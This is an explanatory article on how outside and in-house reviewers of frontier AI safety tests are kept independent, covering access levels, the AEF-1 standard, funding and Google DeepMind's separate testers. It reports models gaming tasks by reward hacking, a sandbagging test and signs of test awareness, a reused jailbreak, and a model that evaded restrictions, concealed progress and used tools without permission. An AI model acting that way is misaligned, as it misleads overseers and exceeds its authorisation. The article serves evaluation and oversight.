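# How reviewers of AI security testing are kept independent

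## What independent review of AI testing means

Independent review of AI testing means having someone other than an AI model's developers run, repeat or check the tests of its safety and security. It mostly concerns large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers test each new model before release and use the results to decide what protections it needs. They describe the tests and protections in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

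A developer that reviews its own AI testing usually does so with a launch date approaching. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) calls self-review a structural conflict of interest because the people who judge whether a model is too risky to release work for a firm that profits from releasing it. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional stake that could bias a reviewer, whether or not it does, so the term doesn't imply dishonesty. Outsiders also help because members of a close-knit team tend to share blind spots. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

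### What the tests measure and who runs them

Capability tests establish what a model could do on its own or in the wrong hands, such as help with a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out AI research without people. Testers often want a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, because a refusal hides whether the model has the ability. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections work, both the model's refusals and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Much of this work is red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Red teamers usually look for a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets past the safeguards. Propensity tests look for unwanted behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging a task. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz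 and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, adds human uplift evaluations, which assess how a malicious person could use a model to carry out a real harmful task.

The developer's own employees do the core of this testing. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or check its tests. Some are specialist companies, such as the security firm Irregular. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks an AI system can finish by itself. Governments also have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers.

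The field is new and underdeveloped. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer has, while a select few had earlier or greater access. Some system cards mentioned outside testing without naming the testers.

### Independence, objectivity and five questions

An independent reviewer is free from control, payment or ties that could sway the result. An objective reviewer reaches conclusions by stated methods and evidence, so that another competent reviewer could reach them too. Reviewers often have both qualities, but can have one without the other. A company employee who publishes every prompt, scoring rule and transcript may produce a result that anyone can reproduce, while a professor with no link to the company may run a careless test. Readers can judge objectivity from a sufficiently detailed report, but to judge independence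 they need facts about the reviewer's relationship with the company, which are often in confidential contracts.

A reviewer can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Five questions separate the parts.

1. Who selects the reviewer? Usually the developer does, and it picks the moment as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes its members as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. A company that chooses its reviewer can also choose a different one next time.
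2. Who pays? Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a light audit of a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous oversight would cost several million dollars a year. The developer is the obvious party to send the bill to. For the two most demanding grades of audit they want the money to come from somewhere else.
3. What can the reviewer see? Access decides which claims a reviewer can check and which ones the reviewer has to take on trust.
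4. Who controls publication? A company may hold a redaction right, meaning a contractual power to remove information from the report before it appears, or it may be able to stop the report altogether.
5. What personal ties exist? A reviewer may have worked for the developer, own shares in it, or hope for a job there. For anything above the lightest audit, Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods, which keep people from moving straight between the two sides.

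The question about publication is easy to underrate because disputes over it may never become public. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and their review did not lead METR to change any conclusions or soften any wording. Still, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That candour counts in METR's favour, but nobody outside can enforce an informal understanding, and a less welcome finding would have put more strain on it.

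### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Outside assessors do quite different jobs under the same name. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them into three functions.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the company's danger threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor can rerun those tests with the same prompts and scoring, and may find a coding error or a score that changes greatly with small changes in wording. An assessor can also check the tests by reviewing documents. For example, a biologist might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. METR's reviews of Anthropic are of this kind. Documents describe how a test or safeguard should work, but a reviewer who relies on them may never see it run.

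Robustness means that assessors test the same safety claim with a method of their own. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, did this with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when it understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead developers to remove its knowledge. The model did not sandbag, and scored between 99.6% and 100% on the tasks. Apollo then read the model's written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The good behaviour is still evidence, but weaker than the scores alone would suggest, because a model that suspects a test may behave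 better than usual.

Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use, or a professional hacker might judge whether a model's skills would work in a real attack. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. So a system card that lists outside experts who helped build a test is not evidence that outsiders checked the result. The experts may well have improved the test, but their help does not make the testing more independent.

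### Levels of access

Experts disagree about how much a reviewer should see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough that outsiders could rely on the verdict. Part of the difficulty is that terms for access lack agreed definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. To fill this gap, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

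| Level | What the reviewer can do with the model | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; perhaps switch off filters or use a version without refusal training | Basic facts, such as a list of safeguards and short assertions about internal test results |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words and some of its internal activity; train it further on the reviewer's own data | Also test methods, sample sizes and performance figures for the safety filters |
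| AL3, white-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states; train it towards any objective; test the filters separately | Also full internal test reports, red-teaming transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data |

Each step down the table removes a kind of guesswork. A black-box tester can only sample answers, and any sample covers only a tiny fraction of what people might type. With word probabilities, the tester can directly estimate how likely a dangerous answer is, even if it never appears in the sample. Further training can bring out an ability that the model has but does not normally show. With white-box access, a tester can look for the ability inside the model, for example in the patterns of activity that accompany deception.

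Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's raw reasoning as black-box access, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrow their three access levels, place it in the middle level. A statement of exactly what the reviewer received is therefore more informative than the name of a level.

Reviewers also need enough time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults, but rarely enough to build a new test or repeat one that broke.

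Brundage and colleagues argue that a reviewer can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company, because the company also runs other versions, some of them internal and with fewer restrictions, and can change a filter the day after the test. They would therefore also give auditors company records, including incident reports, decision logs, and accounts of computing use, and let them interview staff. Their four assurance levels differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first, the auditor accepts most company statements at face value. At the second, the auditor reruns a sample of the internal tests and compares written policy with what staff actually did. The third adds years of continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything, and the fourth aims to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. In January 2026 they judged the fourth infeasible and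 the third very difficult at best.

Developers have a serious reason to limit reviewers' access, because thieves could exploit it. Someone who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its architecture, and a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses would help attackers. Hurel and colleagues count seven categories of such risk, from theft of the model to login credentials that still work after the engagement ends. Reviewers can reduce the risk by running deep tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or by working on company premises. Other industries already manage something comparable. For example, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that EU law requires the largest online platforms to open their source code and relevant data to auditors. The security risk seems to justify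 careful arrangements more than it justifies limiting reviewers to black-box access.

### How much the reviewer's judgement changes the result

Two sets of figures suggest that the results of AI security testing depend partly on who runs the tests.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs the system six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, records which runs succeed, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Before fitting the curve, METR checks for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide how to score each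 one.

The first estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. The model and its answers were the same. A fully independent reviewer who skipped that step would have published a figure about twice as high.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

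- about 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule;
- about 71 hours, with the cheating runs left out, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours, with cheating counted as success.

None of the rules is plainly correct. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours in any case. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used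 to compare models). METR therefore relied partly on evidence from the company under review when its own measurements were unreliable.

A tester has to decide how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write before an attempt ends. According to OpenAI, raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in an AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

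AISI later looked at this more widely. In its *More compute, more capability*, the time horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have truthfully reported that no model could do it. A larger budget does not help on every task, and on a set of health questions every model's performance levelled off early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, recommends reporting capability as a curve over computing budget instead of a single score.

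The budget is one part of the harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let a model carry out a test task. The rest of the harness can matter as much. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could keep track of them over a long run. AISI's red teamers built a custom harness that reused one jailbreak across a series of harmful requests to GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious query OpenAI had given them.

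Stating the methods solves part of this problem. If a report gives the budget, the harness and the rule for handling cheating, a reader can see what the score depends on, which objectivity requires. But someone still has to choose the methods, and a developer has an interest in that choice. It may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and a high one in its advertising. Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone picked a rule to please OpenAI, but the choice could have changed the result greatly, since METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twenty times its lowest.

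### Rules from older fields

Under older standards from other fields, an insider can have some independence, though less than a true outsider. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal computer systems, provides for independent assessors. They must not check their own work or act as advocates for the organisation that hires them, but they may come from a separate part of it. The international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, distinguishes three types in its 2012 edition. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, selling or using what it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body may belong to a firm that makes such products and still inspect for outside clients, provided it keeps the two roles apart. A separate testing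 team inside an AI company would most resemble Type B.

Financial auditing and credit rating show the risks of reviewers depending on the companies whose work they review. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that committed fraud while being audited, as examples of what happens when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. American lawmakers tightened the rules after Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, but conflicts of interest have persisted. Credit rating agencies were similarly dependent on the banks that issued mortgage securities, which chose and paid them and could switch to a rival if they disliked a rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. AI evaluators work in a market with only a handful of large developers, and they need those developers' goodwill for access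 and, in some cases, money.

Reviewers can still do honest work when the client pays them. Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their own systems, and the arrangement works fairly well, probably because the client wants the bad news for its own use. An issuer of securities, by contrast, wanted a grade to show investors, so a flattering grade was more useful to it than an accurate one. AI developers use outside tests to find faults before release and to reassure customers and governments afterwards, and a single engagement often has to do both.

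## AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the standard that outside testers of AI models wrote for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published it with a checklist on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that studies how AI models behave.

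In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman counts twelve member organisations in the Forum. They include METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Bak-Coleman is hostile to the project. He points out that many members get money from the same charitable donors and that staff move between them and the AI companies.

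Developers usually give outsiders special access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. This gave evaluators a practical reason to want a common standard. A shared checklist lets readers learn the same facts about each engagement, and evaluators can point to it when a company proposes worse terms.

### The conditions

AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, not to whole organisations, so an evaluator could meet it with one client and fail to meet it with the next. Some of its conditions are firm requirements, but an evaluator can meet others by telling readers about a problem without removing it.

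AEF-1 requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on what it finds. This rules out a bonus for a clean result or a final instalment that the company releases only if it likes the report. Evaluators may still charge fees. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1 and has published its own version of the rules, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It states in its public reports which arrangement applied.

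**Control.** AEF-1 requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the company whose model is being tested. Disclosing a breach of this condition does not fix it. The condition clearly rules out a company owning its evaluator or appointing the evaluator's directors. What counts as financial control is less clear, as the worked example below shows.

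**Conflicts of interest.** Under AEF-1, the evaluator must clearly report potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. One checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors. Because this question is part of the disclosure condition, a "yes" seems to call for an explanation, not disqualification.

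**Access and resources.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum as open-ended query access, meaning that the evaluator can send the model any prompts it chooses. Ideally the evaluator would also see the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough. These are worded as requirements, but the evaluator decides what counts as enough. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if it considers the access it received inadequate. An evaluator can ask for access but cannot compel a company to grant it, so in practice this part of the standard also relies largely on disclosure.

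AEF-1 requires the evaluator to decide the scope and methods of its tests and how to present the results. The evaluator must also describe the tests in enough detail for readers to interpret them. Under SecureBio's version, a developer sees the report before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the gap materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds some material on its own initiative, such as biological details that could help someone cause harm.

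The rule against hiding bad results is strict as written, but a single sentence can be both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unpublished filter misses a third of dangerous requests. The company can truthfully say that the filter's design and performance are secret and have the finding redacted. Readers may then see only a note that the redactions mattered. OpenAI's legal power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the same problem.

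### A worked example

Tern Labs, an invented nonprofit, has an income of $4 million a year. Half comes from one AI developer, which pays Tern fixed fees to test its models. The developer also gives Tern computing credits for the tests. It owns no part of Tern and appoints none of its directors. It now hires Tern to test a new model before release.

| AEF-1 condition | Tern's position | What decides it |
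|---|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on findings | Meets | The fee is the same whatever Tern reports |
| No organisational control | Meets | The developer has no shares in Tern and no seats on its board |
| No financial control | Disputable | The developer supplies half of Tern's income |
| Conflicts of interest | Must disclose | Tern reports both the fees and the credits; it fails if it leaves them out |
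| Access and resources | Meets, or must report a shortfall | The credits may or may not cover repeated and exploratory runs |
| Control of methods and publication | Meets | Tern writes the report, and the developer can remove only confidential material |

The dispute over financial control is about what "exercise" means. On a narrow reading, Tern meets the condition unless the developer uses its financial power, for example by threatening to cancel a contract unless Tern drops a test. On a broad reading, a company that can halve Tern's income already controls it. The condition doesn't specify what share of income amounts to control. Tern completes its own checklist, so it would probably choose the narrow reading. The broad reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because Tern's managers would know their budget was at risk even if nobody mentioned it. If Tern publishes the 50% figure,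 readers can at least judge for themselves whether the developer controls it.

The credits are worth much less than the $2 million in fees, but they give the developer a separate hold over the work. Adan and colleagues studied who controls the resources behind AI evaluations in twelve African projects and three international testing exercises. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control if nobody can withdraw it during the funded period, but count a provider's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Tern could buy the same amount of computing with a $200,000 grant or $200,000 of credits, but the developer might be able to stop the testing halfway if Tern used the credits.

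Disclosing the credits would no longer be enough if the developer promised to renew them only after a favourable report. The credits would then be a reward for a particular result, and Tern would fail the condition on pay.

Tern would have more trouble meeting the Forum's later demands. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says these evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the company. Tern might pass if all its fees came from evaluations, but not if it also earned a large sum by selling software to the developer. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping if they publish unflattering conclusions. Tern has no such protection. The letter names AEF-1 as one example of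 suitable terms and says far more work is needed.

### Gaps in the disclosure rules

Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He compares the standard with the conflict-of-interest policies of medical and scientific journals and finds it much longer than some of them, yet less complete.

Bak-Coleman's strongest point is that the checklist question about staff covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. It does not cover someone who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or has an offer to start next month. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months before an author submits a paper. In one case he cites, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of that company, and the answer on simultaneous employment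 was still "No". In another, a person moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job.

The condition on control also leaves out competitors. It stops OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, but does not expressly stop Anthropic from controlling that evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and was chosen by OpenAI as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the case shows a gap in the rule, not a breach. American heart associations handle the same problem by letting an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

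The standard is also weak on family ties and donors. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in the tested company to his sister, which no specific checklist question would reveal. He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

AEF-1's general duty covers any relevant potential conflict, even if the checklist has no question about it, so an honest evaluator should report a job offer. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks at METR is METR's own disclosures. But a general duty works best on people who already want to comply. Someone who omits a recent job can say that it did not seem relevant. If the checklist had a question about the past four years, omitting the job would mean giving a false answer. A time limit and a few more questions would easily close most of these gaps, and it is hard to see what evaluators would lose.

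### The stricter proposal for auditors

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists seven lead authors for AEF-1. Four of them (Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster, George Balston and Michael Chen) also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which came out a month after AEF-1 and includes a note that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

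The newer proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is stricter partly because it covers a bigger job. AEF-1 sets a minimum for any outside evaluation, including a two-week test of one model. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe check a company's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, and investors, insurers or governments might rely on the verdict.

Under their proposal, lead auditors would hold no equity in the company they audit, and other team members would disclose theirs. Material income from a client would count as a threat to independence. They also want standard terms of engagement, so a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. This would settle the argument about the word "exercise" for Tern Labs. Half of an organisation's income is material by any reasonable definition, so Tern would have to deal with the threat even if the developer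 had never tried to use its power.

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels grade how much an auditor must take on trust, which is separate from what AEF-1 covers. An evaluator could have no ties to a company and still provide only the lowest level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 in the near term. At any level, they want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. Readers of a report that cites only AEF-1 therefore learn about the evaluator's working conditions, but not how far to trust a conclusion about the company.

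Brundage and colleagues expect even well-paid auditors to lean towards a client because they hope for future work or access. Suppose that a mild report leaves a 10% chance that the developer will not renew its $2 million of contracts with Tern, and a harsh report raises that to 40%. Even though Tern's fee for the current report is fixed, as AEF-1 requires, the harsh report costs it an expected $600,000 in the following year (30% of $2 million). This gives Tern a reason to be mild even though no contract mentions the penalty and nobody at the developer threatens anything. An evaluator that takes no money has a similar incentive if a harsh report means that it will not see the next model before release.

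Disclosure handles this problem poorly because the conflict lies in an expectation about the future. Brundage and colleagues' cooling-off periods would help with individuals who hope for a job at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotation, which can reduce familiarity and the risk that an evaluator becomes captive to a company over repeated engagements. Rotation requires qualified replacements, though, and few evaluators have the skills and security arrangements for this work. An evaluator that rotates off one large developer may also have only three or four others to work with.

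### Ways to pay evaluators

Charitable donors now cover some of the cost of independent testing. Adan and colleagues' scheme treats grants favourably because a donor does not usually control the work during the funded period. Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors with AI investments is a reason for disclosure here too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, which seems right given what continuous oversight would cost.

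Its own proposal is a pooled fund. The leading AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund would be the evaluators' client, so a developer that disliked a report could not simply cancel the evaluator's next contract. The obvious objection is that the companies would still be paying, and that they share an interest in gentle tests even when they compete on everything else. Supporters can reply that an independent board could choose the evaluators and that companies could commit their contributions several years in advance. With both safeguards, a pool would considerably reduce evaluators' dependence on one client. It would do less to reduce their dependence on the industry, since contributors could let the fund shrink when their commitments ran out.

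Governments could buy the evaluations instead. A public agency would choose the evaluator, set the questions and pay from its own budget, so the developer would have no part in the contract. Governments may lack the speed and expertise this field requires, although an agency that hires private evaluators needs only enough expertise to choose good ones, not to run the tests. Political pressure is a harder problem, because a change of administration could end the programme or steer it. One partial remedy is to have a separate body control the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent organisation that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. According to the paper, safety claims rely entirely on evaluations produced by the companies or by vendors they select. This is somewhat overstated, since government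 institutes such as AISI also test models, but it describes most of the market.

Brundage and colleagues recommend writing auditing requirements into government purchases of AI. A government that buys only audited systems creates demand for audits, but the developer may still choose and pay the auditor.

A levy is a compulsory charge on developers that a public body collects and spends on evaluation. The closest precedent is in financial auditing, where the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A fee on those companies provides most of the PCAOB's money. The advantage of a levy over a voluntary pool is that no company can stop paying in protest at a report. Opponents can argue that a levy needs legislation, which is slow, and that a flat charge would burden small developers most. The PCAOB's fee addresses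 the second objection by rising with a company's market value, and an AI levy could rise with revenue or spending on computing. The need for legislation is harder to address, so a voluntary pool could start years earlier.

All these schemes change who pays the evaluator, but the developer still controls access to the model. An evaluator with guaranteed income could still fear losing early access to the next release. To remove the main pressures on Tern Labs, independent funding would need to come with some right to access, either in law or in a long-term contract.

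### Compliance and breaches

AEF-1 has no process for checking compliance. The evaluator fills in and publishes the checklist, and readers have to take the answers largely on trust. Outsiders can catch some errors, and Bak-Coleman found his examples on public websites, including the personal pages of evaluation staff. But no website would show him a clause that ties payment to the result, or an email in which a company asks for a softer conclusion. Outsiders are therefore least able to verify the conditions on pay and control, which are the strictest in the standard.

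The standard also has no procedure for handling breaches. It sets no penalty, and no outside body can withdraw an evaluator's right to cite AEF-1. An evaluator that gives a false answer risks its reputation only if someone finds out, though the damage could be serious for a small organisation that depends on its credibility. There is also no one to settle disputes. If Tern Labs ticked the box for financial control and a critic objected, both could keep citing the same sentence in support of their positions.

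In its September letter, the Forum goes further and calls for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Brundage and colleagues describe a possible enforcer, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. An inspector from such a body could presumably read Tern's contracts and rule on whether the developer controlled Tern. The body would need funding and independence from the evaluators, so the arguments about funding would apply to it as well.

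AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluations, but companies do not have to sign it, so a company can also undermine an evaluation without breaking any promise. If a developer cuts off access halfway through a test, the evaluator can report what happened or withdraw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends putting clear access rights in the contract, partly so that a developer cannot restrict a review midway or block follow-up on a worrying finding. An evaluator could sue over a broken contract, though not over a broken standard, but the company it sued would also decide whether to give it access to the next model. Transluce, which will use AEF-1 to document its pilot inside OpenAI, has agreed a route for complaints to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

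## Company staff as reviewers: Google DeepMind's separate testers and the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

A company's own employees cannot meet AEF-1, because the company controls them and pays their salaries. They still do most of the testing, so it matters how impartial they can be. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, keeps some of its testers separate from the people who build its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different approach in the summer of 2025, when staff at each company tested the other's models.

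### Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations

Google divides its safety tests into development evaluations, which help a team improve a model, and assurance evaluations, which inform decisions about releasing it. Google's safety guidance for developers and the first Gemini report, republished by HackerNoon, describe nearly the same procedure.

1. Throughout training, the model team runs development evaluations. It designs some itself and takes others from academic benchmarks. A typical one is a set of hostile prompts aimed at a single safety policy. The scores tell the team how far the model is from its launch criteria and whether a fix has worked.
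2. At a key milestone, often the end of a training run, a group outside the model team runs the assurance evaluations. It uses standard tests for each modality (text, images and so on), which cover Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities.
3. The results go to the people responsible for governance and review. The model team hears only high-level insights, which it can use to work on fixes.

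Withholding the prompts stops the model team from training the model on the test itself. Suppose the assurance set has 1,000 prompts and the model answers 80 of them harmfully. If the team received those 80, it could train the model to refuse them and get a perfect score next time, even though the model would still fail on about 8% of new prompts of the same kind. If the team learns only that the model gives poor medical advice in Hindi, it has to work on the whole topic, and the next score is still a fair estimate of how the model behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

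Hidden prompts lose some of their value if the team can submit many versions. Suppose it submits ten, each with a true failure rate of 5% on dangerous requests, and the testers run each on 400 randomly chosen prompts. The best of the ten would typically show a failure rate of about 3.3% by luck alone. A company that released that version and quoted its score would understate the risk, even though no developer had seen the prompts. Testing only at milestones keeps this problem small.

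Google appears to have kept the practice. Its developer guidance describes assurance evaluations in the present tense, but that does not establish that any particular model released in 2026 went through them in their original form. The assurance datasets are "strictly held-out" in the first Gemini report but "strictly managed" in the developer guidance, and the second wording could allow some model developers to see them.

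In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that hides test prompts from the whole company. Outside organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the benchmark consortium MLCommons, supply confidential tests for a Gemini Flash Lite model. The tests stay inside a cryptographically protected environment, so Google cannot use them to raise a later score. This protects the tests better than an internal rule, which works only if employees follow it. So far, the pilot covers only one of Google's lighter models.

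### Who can overrule the reviewers

A separate testing team achieves little if the executive in charge of a launch can ignore it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides and may reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

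In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, to decide together whether to release a model. If the model raised serious questions under the policy, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The trust elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The policy did not require the board to approve each release. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

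On paper, Anthropic's chief reviewer had more power than OpenAI's advisory group because he shared authority over the decision. He was also a founder and presumably had much more money at stake than an ordinary tester. At both companies, only the directors could overrule management, and they depend largely on management to tell them when there is a dispute.

In-house findings can stop a launch. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it shortly before a developer conference on 29 September. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had missed the company's thresholds for staying within its authorisation and for telling users clearly what it had done. In some tests, when the normal route was blocked, the model tended to evade restrictions,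 conceal its progress and try to use tools without permission.

This is evidence that OpenAI acts on its own tests, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the reviewers. Some bank analysts also thought the delay made commercial sense, because a data leak could bring claims from large customers. OpenAI also had another product to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which 梁 reports almost matched Astra at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. Reviewers would need more independence if the chief executive disputed their finding and the company had nothing else to release.

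### What separation leaves in place

Google employs both its assurance testers and its model developers. It chooses and pays the testers, and decides what to publish. If a launch is late, senior managers can pressure the testers as easily as the developers. The separation has some value, since the NIST rules accept assessors from a separate part of an organisation, but it mostly protects the test from the model team and much less from the company.

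Equity also ties testers to the company. If reporting a serious fault delayed a launch by a month and cut the company's value by 1%, a tester with $2 million of stock would lose $20,000 on paper, and might recover it all once the model came out. A serious accident would also hurt the stock, so owning it does not always favour silence. For most testers, stock probably matters less than a manager who decides on their promotion and wants to launch on time. It likely matters more for founders and executives, who hold more stock and make the final decision.

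Outsiders also cannot see whether the separation works. In April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had completed assurance evaluations of its latest Gemini model before releasing it. Google had not yet published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and still had not done so a week later, so during that week the public knew that the tests had taken place but not what the results were. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments.

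Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), described the models' safety metrics as "robust". A reader can compare that claim with the scores, but the scores don't show who had access to the prompts, how many versions the testers tried, or whether anyone objected to the release. An outside auditor could check these things with much less work than repeating the tests, by looking at the access records for the prompt files and interviewing a few testers.

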